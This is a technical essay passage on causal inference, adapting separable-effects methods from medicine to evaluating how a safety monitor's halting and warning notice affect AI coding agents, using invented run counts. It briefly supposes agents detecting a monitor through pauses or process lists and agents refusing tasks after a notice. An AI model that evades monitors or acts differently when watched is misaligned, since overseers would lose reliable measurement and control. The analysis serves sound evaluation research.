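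A third condition requires that the completion component, A_S, affect the outcome only by changing whether the unit completes. Stensrud and colleagues call the combination of this condition and partial isolation full isolation. Under full isolation, the CSE captures every way the intervention affects the outcome other than through completion. They consider full isolation implausible for many cancer drugs, since a drug that slows a tumor also relieves the pain the tumor causes. It is easier to defend for halting, because a monitor that sends no messages until it stops a run needn't change the code in runs it doesn't stop.

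*Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) notes that researchers usually accept or reject isolation conditions based on knowledge of the subject. A developer can read the monitor's source code to see what each part does, but the code doesn't show how the agent will respond.

### Runs that vary by chance

The equation for partial isolation applies to individual units, which is too strict for independent runs because two runs of one task can end differently even if the notice does nothing. McGrath and colleagues point out that "no effect on death" can mean either that no individual's survival changes or only that the distribution of survival stays the same.

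For agents, the second meaning requires that the notice leave the probability of finishing unchanged for every task and at every level of anything else that affects both completion and quality, such as how confused the agent is. Finished runs with and without the notice then contain the same mix of tasks and of confused and unconfused agents, even though the individual runs differ. An evaluator can check part of this by repeating each task with and without the notice and comparing its completion rates.

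The CSE calculated from the four arms doesn't depend on the coupling between runs, because each side is an average over the finished runs of one arm. In the example, the SACE can be −5 or −2.5 points depending on the coupling. The CSE therefore has a considerable advantage for evaluators who use a hosted model and can't control its randomness.

### When the SACE equals a CSE

The SACE and the CSE with halting on are both −5 points in the example when each task has a fixed result under each setting. They agree because of monotonicity and full isolation, together with the modified treatment assumption. The argument has four steps:

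1. By monotonicity, every task that finishes with the monitor would also finish without it. The always-completers are therefore the tasks with S(1) = 1, and SACE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = 1].
2. By the modified treatment assumption, the monitor is the same as both parts together, and no monitor is the same as neither part. So SACE = E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | S(1, 1) = 1].
3. By partial isolation, removing the notice doesn't change which tasks finish. The condition S(1, 1) = 1 therefore selects every task that finishes with halting on.
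4. These tasks finish whether halting is on or off. By full isolation, halting doesn't change their scores, so Y(0, 0) = Y(0, 1). Substituting this gives SACE = E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | S(1, 1) = 1], which is CSE(1).

In the counts, the fourth step says that the 600 always-completers pass 480 times with neither part, and also 480 times with halting only.

Stensrud and colleagues derive the result in the opposite direction because they assume that treatment never causes a death. Anyone who survives without treatment would then survive with it, so the always-survivors are the survivors under control, and the SACE equals the CSE with the completion component off. For a monitor that only removes completions, the SACE equals the CSE with halting on. For a treatment that can only add deaths, such as surgery with a risky anesthetic, Piccininni and Stensrud prove the matching result about groups, that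 the always-survivors are the people who survive treatment.

If halting also affects the code in finished runs, the SACE and the CSE differ. Suppose the halting component pauses the agent before each command, and the lost time causes 12 of the 480 passing solutions to fail. The always-completers then pass 480 times with neither component, 468 times with halting only and, as before, 450 times with both. The SACE is still −30/600, or −5 points. The CSE with halting on is −18/600, or −3 points, because both sides of the comparison include the pauses. The other 2 points are the effect of the halting component on finished code.

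The prostate cancer trial of two drug combinations may show such a gap. Zhao and colleagues estimated a SACE of 5.99 points on a 100-point quality-of-life scale after one year (95% interval −4.41 to 10.43) and a CSE of 1.19 points (−4.36 to 8.22). The difference could arise if one combination improved quality of life mainly by slowing the cancer, since the SACE includes that benefit and the CSE excludes it. But both intervals include zero and the two estimates rely on different assumptions, so the trial doesn't establish that explanation.

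McGrath and colleagues describe a simpler connection between the CSE and the SACE. If the outcome component changes no individual's survival, the CSE is a SACE for a different comparison. In the coding example, CSE(1) is the SACE for halting with the notice versus halting without it. Every run that finishes in either arm of that comparison is an always-completer, so we can observe which runs belong to the group. The CSE therefore still compares outcomes in a common group of units, as Rubin requires, but it changes which two settings are compared.

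Zhao and colleagues extend separable effects to outcomes measured repeatedly, which lets them include units that don't survive to the end. Their marginal separable effect fixes the survival component and compares outcomes over however long each person lives under that setting. In the earlier example of an agent maintaining a service, halting stops the first task after one hour and lets the second run for all three hours. Suppose the notice causes all of the monitor's effect on the scores. With halting on, the notice then has no effect on the first task and lowers the total score on the second by 15, so the average effect is −7.5 per task. This average equals the guaranteed-survival effect for the sum of scores, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how long a run would have lasted without halting.

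### Does a useful effect require a split?

Stensrud and colleagues offer an alternative to the SACE, and they also argue that if researchers can't describe a plausible split, it is unclear whether any effect on the outcome apart from the effect on survival, including the SACE, is practically relevant. Without a split, researchers don't understand how the treatment could affect quality of life separately from survival, and they can't propose a treatment that keeps one effect and removes the other. Stensrud and colleagues allow that a split might become plausible later, as researchers learn more about the treatment.

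A defender of the SACE can reply that it doesn't require splitting the intervention. *A First Course in Causal Inference* treats it as an ordinary subgroup effect of the whole treatment. The SACE doesn't isolate one mechanism, so in the example with pauses it includes the harm from both the pauses and the notice.

This reply shows that the SACE is well defined, but Stensrud and colleagues accept that and question its practical use instead. Their objection is convincing for a developer who wants to improve the monitor, because a SACE of −5 doesn't indicate whether to rewrite the notice or shorten the pauses. It is weaker if the monitor is a closed product that a company can only accept or reject. A harmful effect on always-completers is still a reason to reject it, though the company would also need to consider the tasks that the monitor halts.

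Unlike the SACE, the CSE depends on where the developer splits the intervention. In the example with pauses, treating the pauses as part of halting gives a CSE of −3 points. If the pauses don't affect completion, the developer could instead include them in the outcome component with the notice. The CSE would then compare 480 with 450 passes out of 600, a difference of −5 points. Both numbers are correct, but they are the effects of different changes to the monitor. An evaluator who reports a CSE therefore has to state exactly what each component contains.

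### Why software makes the experiment feasible

In medicine, the mixed arms are often hypothetical. Piccininni and Stensrud imagine a trial of cosmetic surgery in which some patients would have the operation with an anesthetic that lacks its dangerous component, and others would receive the standard anesthetic but no operation. The first group would need a drug that may not exist, and the second would take the anesthetic's risk for no benefit. Zhao and colleagues likewise describe the split between survival and quality of life in the prostate cancer trial as conceptual, since no patient received the two components separately.

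The closest medical parallel to the monitor's notice is a message telling people which treatment they received. *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski, 2023) describes a trial that would randomly give people a vaccine or a placebo, then randomly tell them that they had received one or the other. Comparing vaccine with placebo among people who got the same message would isolate the vaccine's biological effect, while comparing the two messages among people who got the same injection would isolate the effect of believing they were vaccinated, which might lead them to take fewer precautions. Researchers have used this "balanced placebo design" to study nausea treatments, nicotine, alcohol and caffeine. With vaccines it raises an ethical problem, because people who wrongly believe they are protected may expose themselves to infection.

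The notice-only arm likewise warns the agent about a monitor that will never halt it. Misinforming an agent in a sandbox puts nobody's health at risk. The evaluator can delete the notice from the prompt or switch the monitor to log-only mode, and run all four arms on the same tasks in the same week.

Four arms of 1,000 runs cost about twice as much as the original experiment, but estimating one CSE requires only two of the arms. *Using NonTargeted HPV Infections in Studies with Risk Compensation* (2026) describes a similar saving for vaccines. If some participants received the vaccine without knowing it, comparing them with a blinded control group would give the biological effect, and comparing them with people who know they received it would give the behavioral effect. A developer who has already decided to keep halting enabled could run only the halting-only arm and the arm with both parts.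 With 600 finished runs in each, the estimate of −5 points has a standard error of about 2.4 points and a 95% interval from roughly −9.7 to −0.3.

Not every safeguard allows this. If a model provider runs a filter on its own servers, an outside evaluator may be unable to change any part of it. A monitor's feedback can also be hard to separate from its halts, for example if one model call produces both a warning and a decision to stop the run. The developer could still use either one and discard the other. But a warning that the agent's next mistake will end the run may affect completion by changing what the agent does next. Partial isolation then fails, even though the software can set the two parts separately.

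## The assumption of independent mechanisms

The assumption of independent mechanisms is that the process that determines whether a run finishes and the process that determines the quality of its code can each change without altering the other. This rules out the agent reacting to the monitor's notice in a way that changes which runs finish. The agent may react this way even though a developer can switch the notice and the monitor's halts on or off separately.

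Let X be the task characteristics that the evaluator has measured, such as difficulty, and let U_S and U_Y stand for everything else that affects completion and code quality. The assumption is then that

S = f_S(A_S, X, U_S), and Y = f_Y(A_Y, X, U_Y) if S = 1.

The outcome component A_Y doesn't appear in the first equation and must not affect U_S. This gives partial isolation, which the conditional separable effect (CSE) requires. The completion component A_S likewise doesn't appear in the second equation or affect U_Y. Together, the two conditions give full isolation, which the CSE doesn't need.

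### Three meanings of "independent"

The equations allow for separate changes, but researchers also use "independent mechanisms" for two other ideas.

Modularity, the idea closest to the equations, means that someone can replace one process without changing the rules the others follow. Economists of the 1940s called this autonomy. Agent software is modular almost by construction. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a run as a chain in which the model chooses an action based on its whole context, a tool returns a result, and the result joins the context for the next action. An experimenter can replace one action, one tool result, part of the context or the model itself, and let the rest of the run proceed from that change.

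Modularity doesn't guarantee partial isolation. If someone replaces a tool result, the model still chooses actions by the same rule, but it applies the rule to a different context. Its later commands may differ, and one of them may get the run halted. The replacement can therefore change whether the run completes, even though the process that decides completion stays the same.

In machine learning, Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf use a stronger idea, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes a system as consisting of modules that "do not inform or influence each other". "Influence" refers to modularity, while "inform" adds a requirement. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) makes this requirement precise by defining two mechanisms as independent if knowing the shortest description of one doesn't help shorten the description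 of the other. No program can compute the shortest description in general, so researchers have to use substitutes.

A monitor can easily violate this principle. If a developer tuned the halting rule on runs in which the agent wrote bad code, anyone who read the rule could learn which mistakes the agent tends to make, although the developer could still replace the rule without changing the agent. Agents also use one language model both to write code and to decide whether to give up, so the two processes probably share a lot of information. Neither the tuned rule nor the shared model invalidates a CSE.

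The assumption of independent error terms means that U_S and U_Y are statistically independent among tasks with the same X. The coding example violates it because a confused agent is more likely both to be halted and to write failing code. The measured variables can still be correlated when the errors are independent. Agents complete easy tasks more often, and their code passes more often on those tasks, so completion and quality would be correlated even if difficulty were their only shared cause.

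| Estimate | What it relies on, besides randomization |
|---|---|
| Total effect on all runs | Nothing further |
| CSE from a four-arm experiment | Parts that someone can set separately, and partial isolation |
| Trimming bounds for the survivor average causal effect (SACE) | Monotonicity, for the narrower version |
| SACE from principal scores | Monotonicity and principal ignorability |

Independent errors matter for the last row because they guarantee principal ignorability. If U_S and U_Y are independent among hard tasks, then whether the agent would finish a hard task with the monitor is independent of the code it would write without the monitor. An evaluator who assumed this in the coding example would estimate an effect of −1.9 points, when the true effect is −5.

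Independent errors don't provide monotonicity. They also don't make S(1) and S(0) independent of each other, because the same U_S helps determine both.

### Single-world and cross-world models

The assumption of independent errors also implies claims that no ordinary experiment can check. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) explain why by comparing two kinds of causal model, using the earlier example of smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks.

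A similar question arises if a monitor affects whether an agent tests its own code before submitting it. For simplicity, suppose every run finishes. Let M(a) = 1 if the agent would test its code when the monitor is set to a, and let Y(a; m) be the result on the hidden tests when the monitor is set to a and the evaluator sets testing to m.

Robins's 1986 model is called "single-world" because each of its independence assumptions concerns one setting of the monitor. For example, one assumption is that Y(1; m) is independent of M(1). An evaluator can check this by running one arm in which monitored agents choose whether to test and another in which the evaluator makes them test. If the assumption holds, agents that choose to test will pass as often as agents that are made to.

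Pearl's model with independent errors also assumes that Y(1; m) is independent of M(0). This is a cross-world assumption because it relates an agent's result with the monitor on to its behavior with the monitor off. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes Pearl's model as a special case of Robins's, with the same restrictions and some additional ones. Robins's model is compatible with the additional restrictions but, as *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) explains, does not impose them.

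The difference matters if a developer asks how often monitored agents would pass if each one tested its code exactly when it would have done so without the monitor. This quantity is E[Y(1; M(0))]. Suppose half of the agents test without the monitor. With the monitor on, tested code passes half the time, untested code never passes, and chance alone decides which agents test. Under independent errors, the answer is

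P(M = 1 | A = 0) × P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = 1) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

But other answers fit the same facts:

| Which tasks would pass if tested with the monitor on? | Tested without the monitor | Pass rate if tested with the monitor on | E[Y(1; M(0))] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Exactly those that agents test without the monitor | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Exactly those that agents don't test without the monitor | 50% | 50% | 0% |

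No experiment that sets the monitor and the testing can distinguish these rows, because we can't observe both M(0) and Y(1; 1) in the same run. Robins and Richardson construct a similar case, in which someone who assumed independent errors would get a wrong answer and no experiment on those variables could expose the mistake. They calculate bounds that don't rely on the cross-world claim. Here, those bounds run from 0% to 50%.

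They mention one way around this, which is to observe a subject under one setting, return the subject to the earlier state and then apply the other setting. This is usually impossible with people but may be possible with agents. An evaluator could run an agent without the monitor and record whether it tests its code. The evaluator could then restore the starting state and rerun the agent with the monitor, making the agent test its code only if it did so in the first run.

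The second run would also have to reproduce the first run's chance outcomes, and sharing a seed doesn't guarantee that once the monitor changes the agent's context. The answer then depends on how the randomness in the two runs is coupled, as the survivor average causal effect (SACE) does.

Zhao and colleagues call the CSE a single-world effect because it fixes one setting of the completion component. The SACE is a cross-world quantity, but according to Robins and Richardson, effects of its kind have the advantage of requiring only that someone can set the treatment, while many other direct effects also require setting the intermediate variable. For an agent that refuses a task, it may be unclear what "setting completion to 1" would mean.

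Some researchers hold that a causal claim is scientific only if an experiment could refute it. Pearl disagrees and treats causation as more fundamental than manipulation. Robins and Richardson take neither side but point out that a claim testable in principle may be hard to test in practice. The experiment may be unethical, its subjects may differ from the original ones, and the test assumes that the intervention changes only what it is meant to change. The first two problems are less serious for agents, because an evaluator can rerun them on the same tasks. The third is just as serious, because a setting in a monitor's software can change more than its name suggests.

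### Five interventions

Partial isolation depends on how an intervention reaches the agent. An evaluator can often trace the path before collecting any data.

The simplest case is an external monitor that halts suspicious runs without notifying the agent. The agent's context stays the same until the halt, so halting affects completion but not the code in runs that finish. Halting is therefore a good completion component, and full isolation holds if the outcome component does not affect completion. But if the agent can detect the monitor, for example because the check pauses it or because the monitor appears in a list of running programs, halting may also affect the code.

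When a monitor runs in log-only mode, an evaluator can observe a cross-world pair for a single run. The evaluator sees directly whether the run finishes with halting off, and can tell from the monitor's log whether it would have finished with halting on. This works because the two settings are identical until the moment of the halt.

A filter that rewrites tool output is harder to isolate. A developer might treat it as an outcome component because it never stops a run. But the agent reads the rewritten output and acts on it, which creates a path:

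filter → tool result → agent's context → later commands → completion.

If the filter removes an error message that the agent needs, the agent may keep retrying until it reaches a cap. Partial isolation therefore fails, even though the developer can remove the filter without touching the model or the halting code. Stensrud and colleagues describe the same kind of path in cancer treatment, where a side effect could lower a patient's quality of life midway through a trial and so affect survival later.

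A notice that an agent reads at the start of a run can affect completion in two opposite ways. It may make the agent cautious, so the agent issues fewer suspicious commands and the monitor halts it less often. It may also make the agent refuse the task or stop early. Either effect violates partial isolation, but the two can offset each other and make the violation hard to detect. The following table shows how this could happen among 1,000 tasks with halting on.

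| Tasks | Finished without notice | Passed without notice | Finished with notice | Passed with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish with or without the notice | 560 | 444 | 560 | 444 |
| Agent stops because of the notice | 40 | 36 | 0 | No finished code |
| Notice prevents a halt | 0 | No finished code | 40 | 6 |
| All | 600 | 480 | 600 | 450 |

The totals are the same as in the four-arm experiment. An evaluator would see equal completion rates and report a CSE of −5 points, although the notice has no effect on the pass rate of tasks that finish either way. The whole difference comes from replacing 40 mostly successful runs with 40 mostly unsuccessful ones.

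A slow monitor affects completion by using up the run's time. Suppose the outcome component is written feedback after each command, and the monitor takes 12 seconds to produce it. Over 100 commands, this adds 20 minutes, so an agent that needs 45 minutes for its own work would miss a one-hour limit. The developer can block this path by stopping the clock during checks. The developer can also add the same pause to runs without feedback, but the result then applies only to agents that experience the pauses. If the delay instead belongs to the completion component, partial isolation can still hold. But an agent that sees its time running out may hurry and write worse code, which would violate full isolation.

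Timing can also ensure isolation. Stensrud and colleagues note that partial isolation may be justified if the outcome component takes effect only after the study ends. An agent evaluator can arrange something similar by showing the notice only at the final step, when the run can no longer fail to complete. The notice can't change which runs reach that step, because the agent hasn't seen it yet.

The evaluator can also wait until runs reach the final step to randomize. If 600 of 1,000 runs reach that step with halting on, the evaluator can show the notice to a random 300 of them and compare them with the other 300. Stensrud and colleagues point out that, under partial isolation, a CSE is equivalent to assigning the completion component first and the outcome component once survival is known. With a late notice, the evaluator can actually assign the two components in that order.

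Using a late notice requires that no cap or halt can apply after it appears, and that the evaluator decides in advance how to score an agent that reads it and refuses to submit. Scoring the refusal as a failure keeps every run in the comparison. The larger drawback is that a late notice is a different intervention. It can affect the agent's last edits but not how the agent worked from the start, so measuring its effect doesn't establish the original notice's effect.

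### What the checks can miss

The notice in the table above passes the four-arm experiment's check on partial isolation because it prevents 40 runs from completing and enables 40 others to complete, so the completion rates match.

Comparing completion rates by task difficulty can expose some of these cases. If the 40 agents that stop all had easy tasks and the 40 that avoid a halt all had hard ones, completion would fall from 90% to 82% on easy tasks and rise from 30% to 38% on hard ones. With 500 runs of each difficulty per arm, the difference on easy tasks is more than three times its standard error. But if both groups had tasks of the same difficulty, this comparison would show no change in completion.

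Stensrud and colleagues also require the rates to match at every time during the study, not only at the end. An evaluator could compare how many runs have ended without a final output after 10 minutes, 20 minutes and so on. This would help if agents that refuse because of the notice do so early, while the halts that the notice prevents would have come later. It wouldn't help if the refusals happened at the same times as the halts would have.

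Chance can also hide a failure in the six-arm experiment, which checks whether the notice and halting together reproduce the original monitor. With 600 finished runs in each arm and pass rates near 75%, the difference between two arms has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a missing part of the monitor that changed the pass rate by 4 points could easily go unnoticed.

Even perfect agreement provides no evidence about the mixed arms. Suppose the notice includes the sentence "This monitor can halt your run", and the software deletes that sentence whenever halting is off. The joint setting still reproduces the original monitor exactly, but the notice-only arm contains a different notice, so the experiment doesn't vary halting while holding the notice fixed. An evaluator would find this problem by reading the prompts rather than comparing results.

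Silent halting allows a check on full isolation that would be difficult in medicine. The evaluator applies the halting rule to the logs of runs that had neither component and selects the finished runs that it would not have halted. If halting doesn't affect the code of runs it lets finish, these runs should pass as often as finished runs that had only the halting component. In the coding example, both groups pass 80% of the time.

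With the pauses from the earlier example, the rates would be 80% and 78%. The evaluator would need about 6,500 finished runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A pass on any of these checks also applies only to the agent tested, since a new model may react differently to the same notice.

### When completion and quality share causes

Partial isolation can hold even when some causes affect both completion and quality, as long as the outcome component doesn't act through them. Such causes matter more for the SACE, because they help determine membership in the group it describes. *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* explains how, using sets of conditions that are together enough to produce a result.

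The analysis concerns a treatment that never reduces survival or worsens the outcome. The agent equivalent could be a tool that saves tokens, and the shared cause U could be whether the agent understands the task. There are then four ways for a run to have what it needs to finish:

- It has enough budget whatever happens.
- It has enough budget if the agent uses the tool.
- It has enough budget if the agent understands the task.
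- It has enough budget if the agent uses the tool and understands the task.

The agent can pass the hidden tests in four similar ways, all of which also require the run to finish. Each of the eight ways may or may not be available for a given task, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible types. If the agent understands the task, 192 of these types finish with or without the tool. If it doesn't, only 128 do. The 64 types that make up the difference are always-completers only when the agent understands the task. These counts don't measure how common each type is.

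A clearer prompt could therefore enlarge the group the SACE averages over without any change to the tool. Suppose 400 of 1,000 tasks finish either way, whether or not the agent understands them, and another 300 do so only if it does. If the clearer prompt raises the share of tasks the agent understands from 50% to 80% in both groups, the number of always-completers rises from 550 to 640.

The analysis also shows when the SACE is zero. Since the treatment can't make any outcome worse, effects on different units can't cancel, so the SACE is zero only if no always-completer needs the tool in order to pass. But even then, comparing completed runs can show an effect, and it can do so among runs with the same value of U. Consider 500 tasks that the agent understands:

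| Tasks | Number | Passed without the tool | Passed with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish either way | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Finish only with the tool | 100 | No finished code | 40 |
| Never finish | 100 | No finished code | No finished code |

The SACE for these tasks is zero, but the pass rate among finished runs falls from 80% (240 of 300) to 70% (280 of 400) because the tool adds runs that pass less often. Comparing finished runs would correctly show no effect if the added runs passed as often as the others. Independent errors would ensure this, because the remaining causes of finishing would be unrelated to the remaining causes of passing. Measuring one shared cause, even an important one, isn't enough if others remain unmeasured.

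The analysis applies most naturally to binary outcomes, such as pass or fail. It also assumes that treatment never does harm, which excludes many monitors. If some always-completers gained from a monitor and others lost, the SACE could be zero even though the monitor changed the results of many tasks.

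## Estimating conditional separable effects from data

In a four-arm experiment, the conditional separable effect (CSE) is simply a difference between two pass rates among finished runs. In the coding example, the estimate with halting on is −5 points, with a standard error of 2.4. With halting off, 900 runs finish in each arm, and the estimate of −6.7 points has a standard error of

√(0.600 × 0.400/900 + 0.667 × 0.333/900) ≈ 2.3 points,

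which gives a 95% interval from about −11.1 to −2.2. Only finished runs add precision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point loss with halting on, the evaluator would need about 1,100 finished runs per arm. Since 60% of runs finish, that means starting about 1,800.

Two arms are enough if the whole intervention leaves completion unchanged. McGrath and colleagues call this a trivial case of the CSE, because nobody has to modify the treatment. They consider the assumption that completion is unchanged reasonable when comparing how two antidepressants affect weight soon after treatment starts. A monitor that posts a notice and never halts a run might also qualify. The monitor in the coding example cuts completion from 90% to 60%, so it doesn't qualify.

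### Predicting an arm that nobody ran

Suppose the evaluator has only the original two arms, one with neither part of the monitor (A = 0) and one with both (A = 1). The CSE with halting on compares both parts together with halting alone. The monitored arm gives the pass rate with both parts, 75%, but the evaluator has to predict the pass rate with halting alone, E[Y(0, 1) | S(1) = 1].

Stensrud and colleagues work out when two-arm data allow this prediction. Besides randomization, partial isolation and the modified treatment assumption, it requires two kinds of condition. Let X be the task's difficulty.

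Positivity requires that every difficulty level found among finished runs occur among the finished runs of both arms:

P(A = a | S = 1, X = x) > 0 for a = 0 and a = 1.

Randomization doesn't guarantee positivity, but the evaluator can check it in the counts. If the monitor halted every hard run, there would be no data on how the notice affects code on hard tasks. The evaluator therefore couldn't estimate the CSE with halting off, but could still estimate the CSE with halting on, which would cover only easy tasks.

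The dismissible component conditions describe the four-arm experiment, whether or not anyone runs it. Each condition lets the evaluator drop a component from part of the calculation. The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of".

- Among finished runs with the same difficulty and the same notice setting, test results don't depend on halting: Y ⟂ A_S | A_Y, S = 1, X.
- Among tasks with the same difficulty and the same halting setting, completion doesn't depend on the notice: S ⟂ A_Y | A_S, X.

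The prediction then takes three steps:

1. Split the missing arm's pass rate by difficulty. It is the sum, over easy and hard tasks, of the pass rate at that difficulty times that difficulty's share of the arm's finished runs.
2. Borrow the pass rates from the unmonitored arm. Since test results don't depend on halting, finished runs with halting alone pass as often as unmonitored finished runs of the same difficulty.
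3. Borrow the shares from the monitored arm. Since completion doesn't depend on the notice and every arm starts with the same mix of tasks, the finished runs in both arms with halting on have the same mix.

The result is a version of the g-formula, which Robins introduced in 1986:

E[Y(0, 1) | S(1) = 1] = Σₓ E[Y | A = 0, S = 1, X = x] × P(X = x | A = 1, S = 1).

In the coding example it gives 76.9%, the same figure as principal-score weighting, so the estimated CSE is 75 − 76.9 = −1.9 points.

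Principal-score weighting and the g-formula use the same arithmetic but have different estimands. Principal-score weighting estimates the survivor average causal effect (SACE) and relies on monotonicity. The g-formula doesn't need monotonicity, and it predicts that 76.9% of finished runs should pass when the agent runs with halting alone, which the evaluator can check by running it that way.

### A cause that the evaluator did not measure

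In the four-arm experiment, 80% of those runs pass, and the CSE is −5 points. The formula is even less accurate with halting off. It predicts a pass rate of 67.7% with the notice alone, but the true rate is 60%. It therefore estimates an effect of +1 point instead of −6.7 points.

Comparing finished runs without the notice shows where the prediction for halting alone fails:

| Tasks | Passed, halting off | Passed, halting on |
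|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% (450 of 500) | 90% (405 of 450) |
| Hard | 37.5% (150 of 400) | 50% (75 of 150) |

Halting removes confused agents, so test results on hard tasks depend on halting, which violates the first dismissible component condition. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019) gives a similar example in which the conditions fail if smoking affects both the event of interest and the competing event and researchers haven't measured it.

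The split satisfies full isolation, but *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) shows that the dismissible component conditions can fail even then. Unlike isolation, these conditions depend on what the evaluator has measured as well as on what the two parts do, so a developer who understands the monitor perfectly can still get the wrong answer from two arms.

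More runs would make the error harder to notice. With 1,000 runs per arm, the estimate of −1.9 has a standard error of about 2 points, so its 95% interval still includes the true value of −5. With 100,000 per arm, the interval would run from about −2.3 to −1.5 and exclude it. A halting-only arm with enough runs would expose the problem, but 1,000 might be too few, because the gap between the predicted 76.9% and the true 80% would be only about 1.4 times its standard error.

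### Covariates measured during the run

An evaluator knows a task's difficulty in advance, but an agent's confusion may become visible only after it starts work. Suppose a grader reads the first ten commands of every run, before the monitor has halted anything, and labels the agent as on track or confused. The label makes no difference on easy tasks. On hard tasks, the invented counts are:

| Label | Runs per arm | Finished, monitor off | Passed, monitor off | Finished, monitor on | Passed, monitor on |
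|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Confused | 400 | 300 | 90 | 50 | 10 |

Let L be the label. The g-formula now averages over difficulty and label together:

E[Y(0, 1) | S(1) = 1] = Σ E[Y | A = 0, S = 1, X = x, L = l] × P(X = x, L = l | A = 1, S = 1).

The monitored arm's 600 finished runs consist of 450 on easy tasks, 100 on hard tasks with the agent on track, and 50 on hard tasks with the agent confused. The predicted pass rate with halting alone is therefore

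(450 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.30)/600 = 480/600 = 80%,

and the estimated CSE is −5 points, the true value. The same method puts the effect with halting off at −6.4, close to the true −6.7.

Using a covariate measured during the run requires the further assumption that the notice does not change it. If the notice confused agents, the monitored arm would contain too many confused runs, and the formula would carry them into its prediction for an arm without the notice. In this example, the evaluator can check the assumption by comparing the share of agents on track in each arm. No halt comes before the label, so any difference would have to come from the notice. In both arms, 100 out of 500 agents are on track.

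With several checkpoints, let L_k be the record made at step k, and let S_k = 1 if nothing has cut the run short by then. Write H_k for the whole history up to step k, including the task's difficulty. The conditions become

Y ⟂ A_S | A_Y, S = 1, full history,

S_{k+1} ⟂ A_Y | A_S, S_k = 1, H_k,

L_{k+1} ⟂ A_Y | A_S, S_{k+1} = 1, H_k.

The last two mean that, at every step, the notice affects neither whether the run continues nor what the next record contains. The g-formula is the same, except that the full history replaces X and L.

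### Three estimators

An evaluator can apply the formula by counting when the covariates form only a few categories. With many covariates, most combinations occur once or never, so the evaluator needs statistical models. Stensrud and colleagues describe three estimators.

In outcome regression, the evaluator fits a model of the test result to finished unmonitored runs, uses it to predict how each finished monitored run would have scored without the notice, and averages the predictions. The calculation that gave 80% is a simple case of this method. The estimate is reliable only if the model is correct.

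Weighting leaves the test results unmodeled and reweights the finished unmonitored runs to resemble the monitored ones. Each run's weight is

W = P(L, S = 1 | X, A = 1) / P(L, S = 1 | X, A = 0).

| Finished unmonitored runs | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 0.9 | 450 | 405 |
| Hard, on track | 100 | 1 | 100 | 60 |
| Hard, confused | 300 | 1/6 | 50 | 15 |
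| All | 900 | | 600 | 480 |

The weighted pass rate is again 80%. This estimator needs correct models of how completion and the covariates behave in each arm.

The doubly robust estimator uses both sets of models, adding the weighted average of the outcome regression's errors on the unmonitored runs to the regression's estimate. Suppose the outcome model ignores the labels and predicts 37.5% for every hard run, which yields 461.25 passes out of 600. Agents on track have 22.5 more passes than predicted, and confused agents have 22.5 fewer. After weighting, the errors total 22.5 − 22.5/6 = 18.75 passes, and adding them gives the correct answer of 480, or 80%. The estimator is also correct if the weights are wrong but the outcome model is right. If both ignore confusion, it returns 76.9%, so double robustness does not protect against an unmeasured cause.

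### Long text histories

The weights require the probability of a run's history under each setting. If the history were just a yes/no label, the proportion of runs with that label under each setting would estimate this probability. But an agent's history may be thousands of words of commands, tool results and reasoning, and a thousand runs will rarely contain the same history twice, so simple proportions are not useful estimates.

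Stensrud and colleagues suggest modeling the ratio of the two probabilities directly instead of modeling each one. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* uses Bayes' rule to model the probability that a run with a given history came from each arm. In an experiment with equal arms, W is the odds that a finished run with that history had the monitor. Among finished runs with confused agents on hard tasks, those odds are 50 to 300, or 1/6. A text classifier trained to predict the arm could estimate these odds.

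Such a classifier can easily identify the arm if the log contains the notice or the agent writes that it is being careful because of the monitor. No unmonitored run then has a matching history, so positivity fails, and the notice has also changed the covariates. The evaluator therefore needs a summary that captures confusion but contains no trace of the notice. Adding detail to the summary makes a hidden common cause less likely but these other failures more likely.

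Zhao and colleagues derive an estimator that uses three groups of models: one for treatment assignment, one for the outcome, and one for survival and the covariates. The estimator is consistent if any two groups are correct. They then simplify it by dropping the terms that require a model of the covariates' distribution. The simpler version needs correct models of both assignment and outcome. In a randomized experiment, the evaluator knows the assignment probabilities, so only the outcome model could be wrong.

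These models can be unnecessary when halting is silent, because the log replay that checks full isolation can also replace the halting-only arm. This works if the monitor decides from the log alone and does nothing else before a halt. Every weight is then effectively 1 or 0, and confusion no longer causes bias because it can trigger a halt only through the log. The replay would be misleading if the monitor gave different verdicts on the same log.

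### When both parts affect the same covariate

*Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* proves that if both components directly affect the same common cause of the two events, no choice of measured covariates satisfies the dismissible component conditions. This can also happen under partial isolation.

Suppose the agent can see a clock and writes worse code when it hurries, but no run ever reaches the time limit. The notice makes the agent spend 10 minutes rechecking its commands, and the halting part adds 10 minutes of pauses, so monitored runs lose 20 minutes and unmonitored runs lose none. A run with halting alone would lose 10 minutes, but we can't tell from the two arms how much of the 20 minutes comes from each part. The data would look the same if the rechecking took 5 minutes and the pauses took 15.

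Recording the two delays separately would give each covariate a single cause, but positivity would then fail because no unmonitored run has pauses. The evaluator could instead stop the clock during checks, which changes the intervention, or run the halting-only arm.

### Two proxies for a hidden cause

An evaluator who can't measure a hidden cause such as confusion may still have proxies, which are imperfect signs of it. *Proximal Causal Inference for Conditional Separable Effects* (Park, Stensrud and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2024) uses two. One is related to the outcome but connected to completion only through the hidden cause, and the other has the roles of outcome and completion reversed.

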